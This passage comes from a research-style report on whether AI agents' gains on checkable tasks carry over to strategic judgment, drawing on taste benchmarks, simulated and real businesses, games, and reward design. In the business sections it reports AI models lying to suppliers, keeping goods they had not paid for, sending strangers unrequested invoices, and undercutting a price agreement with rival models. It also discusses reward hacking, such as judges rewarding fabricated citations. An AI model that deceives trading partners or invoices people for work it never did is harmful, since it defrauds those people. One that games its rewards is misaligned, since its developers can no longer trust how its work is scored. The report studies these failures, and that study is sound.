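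The agents in Greenblatt's projects made many mistakes. They chose poor priorities and tended to declare the work finished before attempting serious improvements. These mistakes rarely made a project fail, because the harness kept the agents working and the tests kept exposing problems. But the tests didn't measure how well the code was organised, and the code's quality was low.

This account separates two meanings of "checkable" that are easy to confuse. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups:

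- tasks that the agent can easily check for itself while it works
- tasks that a developer can score for training or evaluation, but that the agent can't easily check
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, much of the advantage on checkable work comes from feedback during the task. A benchmark with a hidden scoring program may belong in the middle group, which would help explain why horizons on METR's tasks are so much shorter than on large software projects. Greenblatt concluded that a better harness would reduce that difference only moderately, because METR's remaining unsolved tasks are beyond the models' current ability.

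One of those limits is *taste*, by which Greenblatt means making good choices when the answer isn't straightforward. Greenblatt thought models had poor taste in many fields and that it was improving considerably more slowly than their general ability as agents, possibly because taste comes either from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. If so, taste outside heavily trained fields would improve only as fast as pre-training does, which Greenblatt estimates is a half to a third of the overall pace.

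### Measuring research judgment

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 are meant to measure research taste, and their results seem at first to disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

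The results fit the simpler explanation that none of the models is much better than chance at this task, so they are not good evidence that models are getting worse. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The original 60% is at the edge of that range and is the best of several scores, so luck probably helped.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), found nearly the opposite. Models had to make progress on eight open-ended AI research problems by designing experiments and drawing conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of the 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

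These results can both be right because the tests measure different skills. In *TasteVal*, the model gets the result of each experiment before choosing the next. A poor choice wastes some computation, but its result can help the model change direction. In *TASTE*, the model has to judge whole proposals before anyone has carried them out. *TasteVal* also scores what the experiments achieve, whereas *TASTE* scores agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would have turned out better. Finally, choosing the next experiment on a given problem is a narrower decision than choosing which problem deserves a year of work.

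A similar division appears within a single political science benchmark. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study may itself require judgment, so "taste" is probably several abilities that develop at different speeds. A researcher can often see from the design alone that a study can't answer its question, but it may not be clear whether the question was worth asking until other people have tried to build on the answer.

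### Weak transfer, missing feedback or a high threshold

There are at least three possible explanations for the gap between checkable work and judgment, and they lead to different expectations about future models.

The most direct explanation for why models lag at judgment is that developers train them heavily on work with automatic checks, and the gains mostly don't carry over to other work. The earlier experiments on small models support this, since adding more kinds of checkable question hardly helped General-Reasoner at open-ended conversation. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML also fits, as does Greenblatt's view that taste doesn't carry over well between fields. If this explanation is right, models will keep lagging at judgment until developers find a way to train for it directly.

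Another possibility is that models have more of the underlying ability than they can show without feedback. People also make worse decisions when they can't see the results. A founder who could rerun the same year a hundred times would probably look like an excellent strategist. The contrast between *TasteVal* and *TASTE* suggests this explanation, as does the large drop Greenblatt sees when an agent can no longer check its own work. If so, better training might help less than faster experiments, cheaper simulations or a customer who answers the agent's questions.

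Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. Greenblatt also gave the agents a difficult AI research problem with easy, automatic scoring. They had to improve something that was already well optimised, and made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to slightly over a week. They could see their scores throughout, but they had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. *TasteVal*'s results from October suggest that newer models are better at such choices, at least in AI research.

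These two explanations overlap, because training can teach an agent to create its own feedback. The Kimi model trained at Surge AI learned to write tests from the specification, and the model trained on TerminalHorizon's tasks learned to check a 3D scene against views it had left out. If such habits carry over to work without a specification, training on checkable tasks could gradually reduce the need for outside checks, though probably less where feedback is slow.

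The remaining possibility is that models are improving steadily at judgment, but the scoring hides it. If METR's staff rate an evaluation only as useful or not useful, a model's work can go from useless to almost useful while its score stays at zero.

One small test shows how this can happen. A researcher gave 12 models released over three years three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper, *AI Safety via Debate*, in which two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image shows. The programs take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six before picking a winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

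The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. GPT-4 got neither the judge nor the debate right. OpenAI's o1 built a proper debate in one of its three attempts. The later o3 got most of the program right but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the opponents into partners.

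The arithmetic explains the sudden jump. Suppose that a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Going from 50% to 80% is a large improvement but barely increases the rate of complete success, while going from 90% to 99% increases it sharply. The test also suggests that a task may seem impossible to train on only because current models are so bad at it. In 2023 almost every attempt was hopeless, so a checker would have had little to reward. Once models produced partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

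Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks gives this explanation some support. But the debate experiment was a single programming task whose published description made it possible to list the requirements. Nobody has a comparable list for a good research direction. The explanation also fits *TASTE* poorly, because choosing between two proposals can reveal partial ability. A model halfway to expert judgment should score well above 50%, and the newer models didn't.

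All three explanations probably contribute, by amounts that vary by task. An experiment could separate the first two by giving one model the same problems with and without intermediate results. If missing feedback is the main difficulty, the model should perform nearly as well with those results as it usually does on checkable work. If the main difficulty is weak transfer, it should make poor use of them. To test for a threshold, researchers would also have to score the quality of each attempt in detail, not just whether it is usable.

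### What the training was remains secret

Even a perfect explanation of the gap wouldn't show what kind of training produced it. METR's measurements would be identical for a model with a 27-hour time horizon whether it had practised only on tasks that take people an hour or on thousands of 27-hour tasks. In the first case, its horizon would be strong evidence that long-horizon competence grows from short skills, but in the second it would be almost no evidence of transfer.

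The results on judgment are just as ambiguous. Models may be weak at choosing research questions because training on checkable tasks doesn't teach it, or because developers have hardly tried to train for it. Claude Opus 5.5's strong result on *TasteVal* could come from general skill that transferred, from feedback during the experiments, or from direct practice at choosing AI experiments. AI companies have a reason to provide such practice, since a model that chooses experiments well would help them build the next one.

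Outside evaluators can learn more than the public, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both METR and Anthropic very uncertain.

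To make the horizon figures useful for judging whether training on short, checkable tasks produces long-horizon agency, companies would have to publish how long their training tasks were, how many had automatic checks, and how they rewarded the rest. The best evidence would be a comparison between models trained with and without the longest tasks, which is missing for GLM-5.3. An AI company could run that comparison on a smaller model for a small fraction of the cost of its main training run, and it could publish the result without revealing the tasks.

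## Strategy in simulated businesses and games

Tests of research judgment mostly measure single choices, such as which proposal to fund or which experiment to run next. Running a company takes a long series of choices that affect one another, and evaluators can't wait years to see whether a model chose well. Researchers therefore have models run simulated companies, where a year passes much faster, or play games whose result comes at the end. These tests come closest to measuring *strategic competence*, the ability to choose goals, priorities and plans well when their results are delayed and uncertain.

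### One simulated year

In *CEO Arena*, a simulation by Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), eight companies start with equal resources and compete for the same customers for 500 days. Each week, the model running a company can change its prices, orders, advertising and development spending. New stock arrives after 5 to 10 days and extra capacity after 21 to 49, while development projects typically take 45 to 150 days. The table divides a year of such work into four parts.

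| Part of strategy | Example | When the company learns whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Spending most of the advertising budget on one group of customers | Over several weeks, as orders come in |
| Investing early | Starting a project to improve the product | Months later, once the better product has had time to sell |
| Modelling rivals | Cutting a price only if competitors are unlikely to match it | After the rivals' next few decisions |
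| Revising a failing plan | Closing capacity that the company isn't using | Costs fall within about a week, but the company never learns whether demand would have recovered |

Timing matters most for investments. Suppose a project costs $100,000, takes 100 days, and then adds $1,000 a day to profit until the year ends. If the company starts it on day 30, the project earns $235,000, for a net gain of $135,000. If the company starts it on day 200, the project earns $65,000, for a net loss of $35,000. Day 165 is the last start date that breaks even. Ninety days after either start, the company has spent $100,000 and the project has earned nothing, so a reward based on cash at that point would train a model never to invest.

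Starting the project takes a single command, so a model that carries out its plans without mistakes could still lose the $35,000.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, began as a test of coherence. Models ran a simulated vending machine, doing simple jobs such as ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't tend to happen when the model's context filled up, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the cause.

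Current models rarely have this problem, and the newer version of the test is harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It must find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and cope with late deliveries and demands for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers.

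There is no measured human score, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' calculated estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as Astra. The estimate suggests that models now stay coherent for the whole year but still miss most of the available profit. The record score has risen steadily, by about $822 a month, which looks slow beside the exponential growth in METR's time horizons.

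Programming skill doesn't predict these scores well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 167 to 164, on an index of software benchmarks. But Fable 5.1 made only $5,422 with its vending machine, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, made $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5. If one general ability to plan explained success at all these tasks, the rankings should agree more closely.

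The scores also depend on how willing a model is to deceive. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. But Andon Labs found that Astra, which had the top score, never lied.

Models show more signs of strategy when they compete. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both rivals, and this depended on predicting that they would keep to the agreed minimum. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could later dictate the competitor's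 prices, a plan with only a delayed benefit. However, both are familiar business tactics, and the models could have learned them from ordinary text without reinforcement learning.

### Simulated start-ups

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company, which offers more ways to invest in the future than a vending machine does. The company starts with $1 million and no customers and runs for 500 days. The model can set prices, fund research, buy advertising, negotiate with large customers and study 19 tables of company data. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they are willing to pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales.

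Sixteen models each ran the company three times. Only three models finished any run above $1 million. Claude Fable 5 did best with $12.6 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, but Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. A simple program that kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers made $15.8 million. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that about $2.2 billion was possible.

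The comparison with the program is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best one. The models never had that feedback. Still, the program's success shows that a good plan could be simple, and no model found one as good.

Long histories are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the harness cleared the model's history each simulated week and kept only the instructions and the model's file of notes. The test was therefore a series of short episodes linked by notes, though a model could still write poor notes. Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't help, and every model tested finished with less money than it started with. Those losses don't necessarily show bad strategy, because a company with no customers may need more than 50 days to earn back its first investments.

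The records of individual runs are more informative about strategy:

- **Priorities.** Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors were slower to copy. Grok 4.20 put in 11%, and all three of its companies went bankrupt.
- **Delayed results.** Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models did.
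- **Rivals.** For Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitor made the task much easier.
- **Revision.** Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the run, while Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting.

These patterns fit the idea that strategic skill separates strong models from weak ones, but they come from a few models and could have other causes. In a result that bears on transfer, Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, than in the researchers' minimal harness. Both products are built for programming, and the models took far fewer actions per simulated day in them. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software work caused this.

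Other simulations from the first half of 2026 gave similar results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, and only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. One common failure was taking on too much work at once. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had models manage a company's finances over 132 simulated months. Only 16% of runs lasted to the end, and larger models weren't reliably better.

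Some newer models have done better against a fixed rule. In *CEO Arena*, GPT-6 Astra made an average of $117,000 over 24 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol made $98,000, while a fixed rule chosen from a search of 75 simulated worlds lost $47,000. Qwen 3.8 Max made a small profit. The other five models did worse than the rule, including Claude Sonnet 5, which lost $314,000.

Yan and colleagues also measured how each model affected its rivals by replacing it with the rule, keeping the other seven companies the same, and running the market again. On average, each rival made $50,000 more against Astra than against the rule, and $32,000 less against Sol. Astra regularly cut unused capacity and excess stock. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and shrank the company when demand weakened. These quite different strategies earned similar profits, which makes it hard to train for strategy by rewarding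 particular behaviour. Qwen wrote down in advance the conditions under which it would reverse a change in price or budget, a simple way to make sure it revised a failing plan.

Developers haven't disclosed whether they train these models on business simulations, so the rising scores aren't clear evidence of transfer. *Vending-Bench* has been public since February 2025, and developers have had plenty of time to build similar simulations for training.

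### Real businesses

Models have done much worse with real customers. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The models sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 real visitors and earned nothing from customers. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't requested. The researchers cancelled the invoices. Almost every model also chose to sleep for most of the three days.

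In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported that 15 businesses created and run by AI had all lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of which went to the five businesses run by an Anthropic model. The five run by an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing. They lost less partly because the model made little effort to run a business. It avoided spending on advertising during the 77-hour trial, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026).

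Few people could build a profitable company in three days either, and neither trial included a human comparison. The trials are also too short to test whether a model would invest wisely or recover from a bad year. They do show models failing at an early part of strategy, finding something people want and a way to reach customers. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a working phone app for 24 hours. It made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users, and gained only five.

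### Games with unknown rules

On one test of exploration and planning, models went from almost complete failure to better than typical human performance within months. Chollet (2026) introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People could solve all of the games, but leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

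The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the next-best model's score. In August, Karten, Zhang and Thomas raised Opus 5's score to 95.5% with a new harness, described in *Prime Agent*. The harness combines Zhang and Khattab's Recursive Language Model with a system that lets the agent rewrite its own instructions, skills and notes as it learns.

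GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This result also depended on the harness. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning and used compaction. In another run with that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from testing about 500 members of the public.

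These scores aren't exactly comparable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring originally compared models with the second-best human player on each level but now uses more typical play, which is an easier standard. Outside developers generally report scores on the public games, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* notes, whereas Astra's scores come from games that aren't public. Neither difference comes close to explaining a rise from below 1% to 99.9%.

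It is less clear what training produced the rise. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the model on the public games or similar ones. The test games were different from the public ones, so Astra couldn't have memorised the solutions, but it could have practised the general approach. The large effect of the harness suggests that Opus 5 and Astra already had much of the ability and lacked a good way to keep track of what they had learned.

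*ARC-AGI-3* tests whether a model can discover a goal and revise its picture of how a world works, which are both parts of strategy. But the games always respond to the same action in the same way, and the player sees the response at once. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Together with the business simulations, these results suggest that models now explore very well when feedback is quick and exact, but much less well when it is late and noisy.

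### Training on games

Training experiments on games give some evidence about where strategy comes from, which evaluations of finished models can't show. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tried to teach language models chess through reinforcement learning. In one version, the model received a reward only if it chose the best move in a position. In the other, a separate network trained on chess rated each possible move, so a good move received partial reward even if a better one existed. The second version often worked better, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers think the models had learned too little about chess in pre-training for reinforcement learning to make up the difference.

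This is evidence against the idea that enough dense feedback produces strategy. The network's rating of a move reflected how the game was likely to end, so the model could be trained on that information without finishing the game, but it still didn't become a strong player. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding whole games would have worked better, because both versions rewarded single moves.

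DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn from whole games, with only the final result as its reward. It became stronger than any human at chess by playing about 44 million games against itself and searching ahead before each move. A system can therefore learn excellent strategy from outcomes that arrive only at the end if a computer can play the game quickly and with little enough computation, which no one can do with a company.

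Negotiation also requires predicting what other people want. In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players make private agreements and then move at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. Meta's Cicero (2022) ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online league. A separate planning system, trained partly through self-play, made its plans, and a language model wrote messages to suit them. Because Cicero's developers trained its strategy directly on the game, its success is not evidence that a language model will learn to plan from short tasks.

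In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues tested whether playing games improves reasoning on other tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it play a three-card version of poker against itself. Its mathematics results improved by 8.6% and its general reasoning by 8.4%, more than when it was trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers attribute this to habits that also help with mathematics, such as calculating expected values and working through cases. A model that had already learned to reason gained only 2.0% on average from the method, so some of the larger gains may be due to the Qwen model's lack of earlier reasoning training.

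*SPIRAL* mainly shows transfer from strategic games to short reasoning problems, whereas the first hypothesis requires transfer in the opposite direction. *MARS* (2025) is more relevant because it tests whether strategy learned in some games carries over to others. After self-play on several strategic games, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by up to 28.7% on games it hadn't practised. This suggests that strategy can transfer between games to some extent. But all of these games are short and have clear winners, and the model was trained on strategy directly.

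### Whether simulators are too clean

A simulator has unchanging rules and an exact final score, and a developer can run the same year as often as needed, whereas a founder gets one attempt in a market whose rules nobody has written down. Good results in a simulator may therefore show only that a model, or its developer, has learned how that simulator works. For example, the researchers found the fixed rule in *CEO Arena* by running dozens of simulated worlds. Some simulators also have unrealistic weaknesses. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in *Vending-Bench* and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

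This objection is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it does much less to explain low ones. During an evaluation, the model can't repeat the year, sees customers only through noisy records, and has to learn while the market changes. A model that fails under those conditions will probably struggle in a real market too, and the trials with real money suggest the same. The important exception is that real customers can explain why they are leaving and answer a manager's questions, so a simulator that reduces them to sales figures may make the task harder than it should be.

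Records from real businesses could make simulations more realistic. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) shows how the operating histories of cafés, shops and radio stations run by AI can become repeatable tests. Such a test can present a model with a real situation, but the records can't show how customers would have reacted to a decision the business never made. The evaluator still needs a simulator or a judge to score that decision.

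## Training signals that replace slow outcomes

To train a model in strategy, developers can replace the slow outcome with an immediate reward, such as an expert's rating of a plan. This helps only if plans that earn more reward also tend to turn out better.

Training can weaken the link between a signal and the slow outcome it replaces, because it favours whatever scores highest, including outputs that were scored too high by mistake. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good plans, and a judge's ratings have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-rated plan will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Random errors largely cancel out over many updates, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

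### Expert checklists

A *rubric* is a checklist for grading answers to a particular request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, and a judge model checked which of them each attempt met. In the simplest version, the reward is:

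r = Σ w_j c_j ÷ Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to recommend emergency care. An answer that omits this but meets the other three scores 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.66, although following it could kill someone. Gunjal and colleagues compared several such rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating.

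| What the judge had when rating an answer | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Training with rewards based on either a reference answer or a rubric raised HealthBench scores by about 8 points, and using a reference answer to write the rubric raised them by 12. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them, but training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions. The best rewards depended on someone already knowing what a good answer contained. Doctors often know this for medical questions, but nobody can write a reference answer for how a particular company should spend the next year.

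*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 requests, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The model's reward was the share of criteria it met. On new requests, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

Every training request needed only one reply, but the model also improved in conversations. On a test of whether it still followed instructions from earlier turns, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suspect that tracking many requirements in one request takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over many turns. This modestly supports the idea that training on short tasks helps with longer ones, but it comes from a single training run at Surge AI.

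The same paper gives examples of how rubrics fail. A user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. In another case, a criterion ruled out alliteration in poems, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". To catch such problems, the experts edit an answer so that the right verdict changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. This check works only if the experts know the right verdict.

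### Reward models and AI judges

Reward models don't need written criteria. Yin and colleagues greatly improved a model's conversation by training it with a reward model, then checked whether it had only learned to write longer replies. Its replies did get longer, but under a scoring rule that discounts length and formatting, the model trained on chat still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier.

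Other superficial features can still mislead a judge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model favoured replies from fully trained models over those from their base versions 86% of the time. The trained models' replies averaged 1.31 citations, and the base versions' averaged 0.09. A reward that favours citations could teach a model to add them whether or not the sources exist. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses a stricter reward. A judge reads the cited passages and gives each claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A report can score well on this check without answering the question.

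*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a case in which combining judges with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

### Forecasts whose answers are already known

A judge usually has no more information about the future than the model it is judging. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can only reassess the same information, whereas the outcome of a real event adds new information.

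Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. In 2025, a developer gives it news from before August 2024 and asks whether two companies will complete a merger by January 2025. Because the developer already has the answer, which isn't in the model's training data or the news provided, the model's forecast can be scored within a single training step instead of after five months.

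The model answers with a probability p, and the developer scores it with the *Brier rule*:

score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model can bring the first term to zero by forecasting q, but the second term comes from chance and no forecaster can reduce it.

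In training, the reward is the negative of the score. Suppose four attempts at one question give forecasts of 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.36, with a mean of −0.155. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.145, +0.065, −0.005 and −0.205, so the update favours the reasoning behind the two higher forecasts. If the true chance was 60%, those forecasts were too high, but similar questions with the opposite outcome should correct the error.

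The usual next step in group relative policy optimization, dividing by the group's standard deviation, teaches the model to be overconfident here. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and a model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so it scores lower on average, as it should. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 100% forecast therefore gets +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the other 10%, so training favors it.

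*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. The share of a model's forecasts that were below 10% or above 90% was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. Without the division, the model also began mixing Chinese into its English and writing gibberish until the researchers added penalties for both. They showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it could remember the outcome.

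In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search for its own evidence and forecast each event at several earlier dates. The table compares these experiments, but *AlphaBet*'s scores are on a different scale because they add up the errors for every possible outcome.

| Experiment | Brier score before | Brier score after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 0.215 | 0.190 | Betting market: 0.151 |
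| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained model seven times as large: 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

The 2025 model, which averaged seven forecasts per question, closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market. The 2026 model started out barely better than always answering 50%, so part of its improvement may have been easy.

Yes-or-no questions also reward bad reasoning, since a guess is right half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. With only a Brier-style reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A correct answer given with 10% confidence received a reward of just 0.19,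 so the model gained little from guessing correctly on hard questions. Adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer reduced "Unknown" responses to about 4%. The training also made the model's confidence more accurate on science and factual questions unrelated to forecasting.

More than 40% of the forecasting questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, and training the model without removing these leaks made it worse at forecasting.

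However, forecasting may not need special training. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the top AI systems are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters. As far as Mantic knows, those systems use general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting, plus software that gathers relevant information.

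### What past records leave out

The method removes the wait only for outcomes that have already occurred. If a model's training data ended seven months ago, past questions can test its forecasts only up to seven months ahead. A developer who wants to train on two-year forecasts needs a model whose training data ended at least two years ago.

A deeper problem is that the model's predictions don't affect the events in these experiments. An election has the same result whatever probability the model gives it, so one past result can grade any number of attempts. But a company's results depend on what its managers do. If a model proposes entering a market that the real company stayed out of, there is no record of what would have happened.

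Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore give bad advice. Suppose that cutting prices raises any company's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90% for healthy companies and from 30% to 40% for struggling ones. If 10 of 100 healthy companies and 90 of 100 struggling ones cut prices, 45% of the companies that cut prices survive, compared with 75% of the rest. A model without data on which companies were struggling would learn both figures correctly, but anyone using them to choose a policy would never cut prices. Better records would help, but records rarely contain everything the managers knew.

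Forecasting alone was enough to make a profit in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 trading simulation. They simulated buying one share on each of 1,265 questions at the market's price, and their model made $52, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1. One-share bets hardly move a market, so the model didn't need to predict the effects of its own trades. But a company that enters a market changes its rivals' behaviour, and a model forecasting the result would have to predict that too.

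*AlphaBet* shows a similar gap within the model's own work. A version that kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next did slightly worse than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast earned its own reward from a real-world outcome, so a useful note got no credit for improving a later forecast.

### Research taste

Citation counts are another past outcome that can serve as a training signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period. Training rewarded a model for picking the more-cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It did as well on papers from 2025, after its training period. The gains held after controlling for authors and institutions,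 so the model hadn't just learned to recognise famous laboratories.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model to propose research ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of the other ideas in its group that it beat. When three language models compared the trained model's ideas with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time. But a model trained with a judge that had never learned from citations was still preferred 73.0% of the time, so citations account for less than a third of the gain over 50%.

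Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that they were good. The judge had learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the findings, so it may reward a proposal for sounding like a success. Papers on popular subjects also tend to get more citations, and some important papers get few for years. This may be why a model can predict citations well while the models in *TASTE* did little better than chance at choosing between proposals.

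Experts can also rate ideas directly. *TIGER* (2026) trains a reward model on researchers' own ratings of ideas, using 320 research requests for training and 80 for validation. Such ratings take much less time to collect than citations, but they record what a researcher thinks of an idea before anyone has tried it.

### A stronger model as teacher

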